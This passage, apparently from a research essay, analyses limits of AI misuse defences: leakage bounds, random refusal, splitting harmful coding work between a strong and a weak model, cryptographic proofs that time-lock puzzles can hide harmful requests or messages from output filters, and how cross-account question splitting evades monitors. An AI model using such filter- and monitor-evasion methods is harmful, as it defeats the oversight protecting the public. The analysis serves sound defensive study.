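The proof has a gap. Suppose an attacker thinks a missing ingredient is equally likely to be A, B or C. Only learning that it is A would be dangerous. One harmless answer reveals whether it is C, and another reveals whether it is B. Each answer alone has an expected leakage of (2/3) · (1/2) · ln 1.5 = 0.135. Together they leak (1/3) · ln 3 = 0.366, which is more than twice as much, even though the extra term is zero here. The proof goes wrong in a step that sums over all conclusions instead of only the forbidden ones. The limit of *kε* does hold in such cases if *ε* also covers what an attacker could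 learn from an answer after receiving earlier ones.

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to refuse at random. Let *L* be the expected leakage of the most revealing answer. If the system delivers each answer with probability *t* and otherwise sends a stock refusal, which reveals nothing, the leakage is at most *tL*. To keep this within *ε*, the defender sets

*t* = min(1, *ε*/*L*).

If refusals are worthless to harmless users, the model's usefulness falls to the same fraction *t*. With *L* = 1 and a total limit of 0.5 over ten questions, *ε* is 0.05 and users get 5% of their answers. A developer could restrict these refusals to dangerous subjects, but people with legitimate work in those subjects would still be refused.

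A cleverer method can't entirely avoid the trade-off. Let *U* be what a harmless user wants to know, *V* what an attacker wants to know, and *Y* the answer that the system delivers. Write I for the information that one quantity gives about another, and H(*U* | *V*) for the uncertainty about *U* that remains once *V* is known. Then

I(*U*; *Y*) ≤ I(*U*, *V*; *Y*) = I(*V*; *Y*) + I(*U*; *Y* | *V*) ≤ I(*V*; *Y*) + H(*U* | *V*).

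The information about *V* consists of a forbidden part, which is at most *ε*, and a permitted part *R*. The usefulness of the answer is therefore at most

*ε* + *R* + H(*U* | *V*).

If a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same fact about growing a pathogen, H(*U* | *V*) is zero, and the answer can help the researcher by at most *ε* + *R*. If the user wants a bread recipe, H(*U* | *V*) is large and the limit hardly matters. The trade-off is therefore severe only where harmless and harmful interests overlap. The limit also assumes that the system treats the researcher and the attacker alike, but a company that can verify who they are can treat them differently. Developers can't calculate *ε* for real conversations, because they don't know what each attacker already believes.

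### Combining a strong model with a weak one

An attacker can get the pieces from different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker who gives the difficult but harmless work to a strong model and the easy but harmful work to a weak one with fewer safeguards.

In one test, models were asked to write 300 programs that performed a task correctly but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused and never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time, or 3.3% when it did the work in two steps. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama added the flaw, the success rate rose to 42.7%. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

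The code was secure when Opus delivered it, so no check on Opus's answers could have prevented this without blocking ordinary programming. The argument applies whenever a weak model will make the harmful change and a strong model does something the weak one can't. The best objection is that the strong model may add little to what attackers already have. Mistral 7B, a free model, succeeded 24.3% of the time alone, and help from Opus only roughly doubled that, to 49.7%.

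### Filters that run out of time

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to construct models that no efficient outside filter can make safe. Only one of their five main theorems concerns answers.

| Theorem | What the filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
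| 2 | Prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| 3 | Prompts, when the model has a public key and a matching private one | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| 4 | Answers together with their prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model |
| 5 | Prompts, which the filter may edit | A watermark can survive those edits | Efficient ones |

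Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on it. Ball and colleagues use a puzzle that starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

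*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*, where *n* = *pq* for two secret primes.

With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, solving the puzzle takes ten squarings and gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. With large primes and billions of squarings, this shortcut is far faster.

For Theorem 1, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. The result looks like random bits. A text generator normally uses random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker can use these bits instead and get a prompt that reads like any other. The specially built model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and obeys the request. A filter that runs for much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle.

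Theorem 4 applies the same method to the answer. A malicious model hides a message behind a puzzle in ordinary-looking text. An "oracle" determines whether the answer is harmful by solving the puzzle and judging the message. The oracle stands for the answer's effects in the real world, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that outside filters can't make a model safe without access to its internals.

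That conclusion is too broad for jailbreaks. Theorem 4 proves that *some* model and *some* definition of harm defeat every efficient filter, but a company only needs a filter that works for its own model and the harms it has chosen. Ball and colleagues note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The person reading a jailbroken answer also has to understand it, and if they can solve the puzzle without a secret key, so can a defender willing to spend as much time. The theorem is more relevant to plans whose bad effects nobody can foresee, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

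Ball and colleagues admit that the model in Theorem 1 is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. They cite the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016 through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Their argument is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it doesn't show how often such attacks will happen. Like smoothing certificates, the theorems apply only where their premises hold. They also don't cover checks on the model's internals, such as probes.

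### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

Nobody has proved these assumptions, and the AI results of autumn 2026 have made some of them less certain. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the result that received the most attention. The hypothesis was that solving certain logic problems takes exponential time in the worst case. None of the five theorems relies on this hypothesis, and a faster-than-exponential algorithm can still be far too slow to break a cipher.

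The puzzle in Theorems 1 and 4 would fail if factoring large numbers became easy. According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), no laboratory had published a fast factoring method by 29 November, and nobody had demonstrated breaking a full-size key for RSA, the encryption system that depends on factoring being hard. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that a researcher factored an 896-bit number in September by adapting existing software. Keys in common use have 2,048 bits and are far harder to factor.

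A large quantum computer would break the puzzle. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from the learning-with-errors problem, which may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with these puzzles. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a faster method, written largely by ChatGPT, for solving some versions of the problem. The method depends on unproved premises and would be faster only for astronomically large instances.

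On 2 December, US agencies warned that discoveries by AI companies affect some encryption in current use, though they saw no immediate, widespread threat (EconoTimes, 2026: *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography*). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) attributes the warning to unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic. No published result refutes any of the assumptions, but they deserve less confidence than they did in 2025.

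If one of these assumptions failed, the proof that depends on it would fail, but existing filters would be no better at catching attacks. Some results need no such assumption. If the attacker and the model share a random key as long as the message, as in the CAKE example, the code is unbreakable however fast computers become.

### Monitoring across conversations

Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers should treat harmful answers as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A monitor that checks all of a user's conversations can detect harmful combinations of answers that a check on one answer would miss.

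The monitor needs to do more than count flags from the ordinary checks. In the 2024 experiment, decomposition attacks by the Llama model on biology questions raised only 0.03 flags per attack, or about one flag for every 200 questions asked. PAIR with the Mistral model raised about two flags per attack on chemistry questions, so counting flags would catch jailbreakers much sooner than people who split their questions. To catch people who split their questions, the monitor has to judge what the questions would achieve together.

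A monitor may need a long history of questions to identify an attacker. As a rough example, suppose that one user in a million is planning a weapon, and that such a person is twice as likely as anyone else to ask each question the monitor sees. If the questions were independent evidence, each one would double the odds that the user was planning a weapon. The odds would be 32 in a million after five questions and about even after 20. If the attacker spread the 20 questions evenly over five accounts that the monitor couldn't link, the odds for each account would be only 16 in a million.

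A chemistry student who asks one question about a reaction will probably ask several more, so real questions aren't independent. The monitor would therefore need more evidence, or more revealing questions, than it would if they were. Even within one conversation, the monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested failed to flag most successful jailbreaks. Monitoring also requires a company to store conversations for longer, which reduces users' privacy.

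Monitoring is most likely to work against long projects in which many questions come from one account. It is weakest against someone who needs only a few answers or splits the questions between different companies' models. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, but they still wouldn't see what an attacker does with an open model on their own computer.
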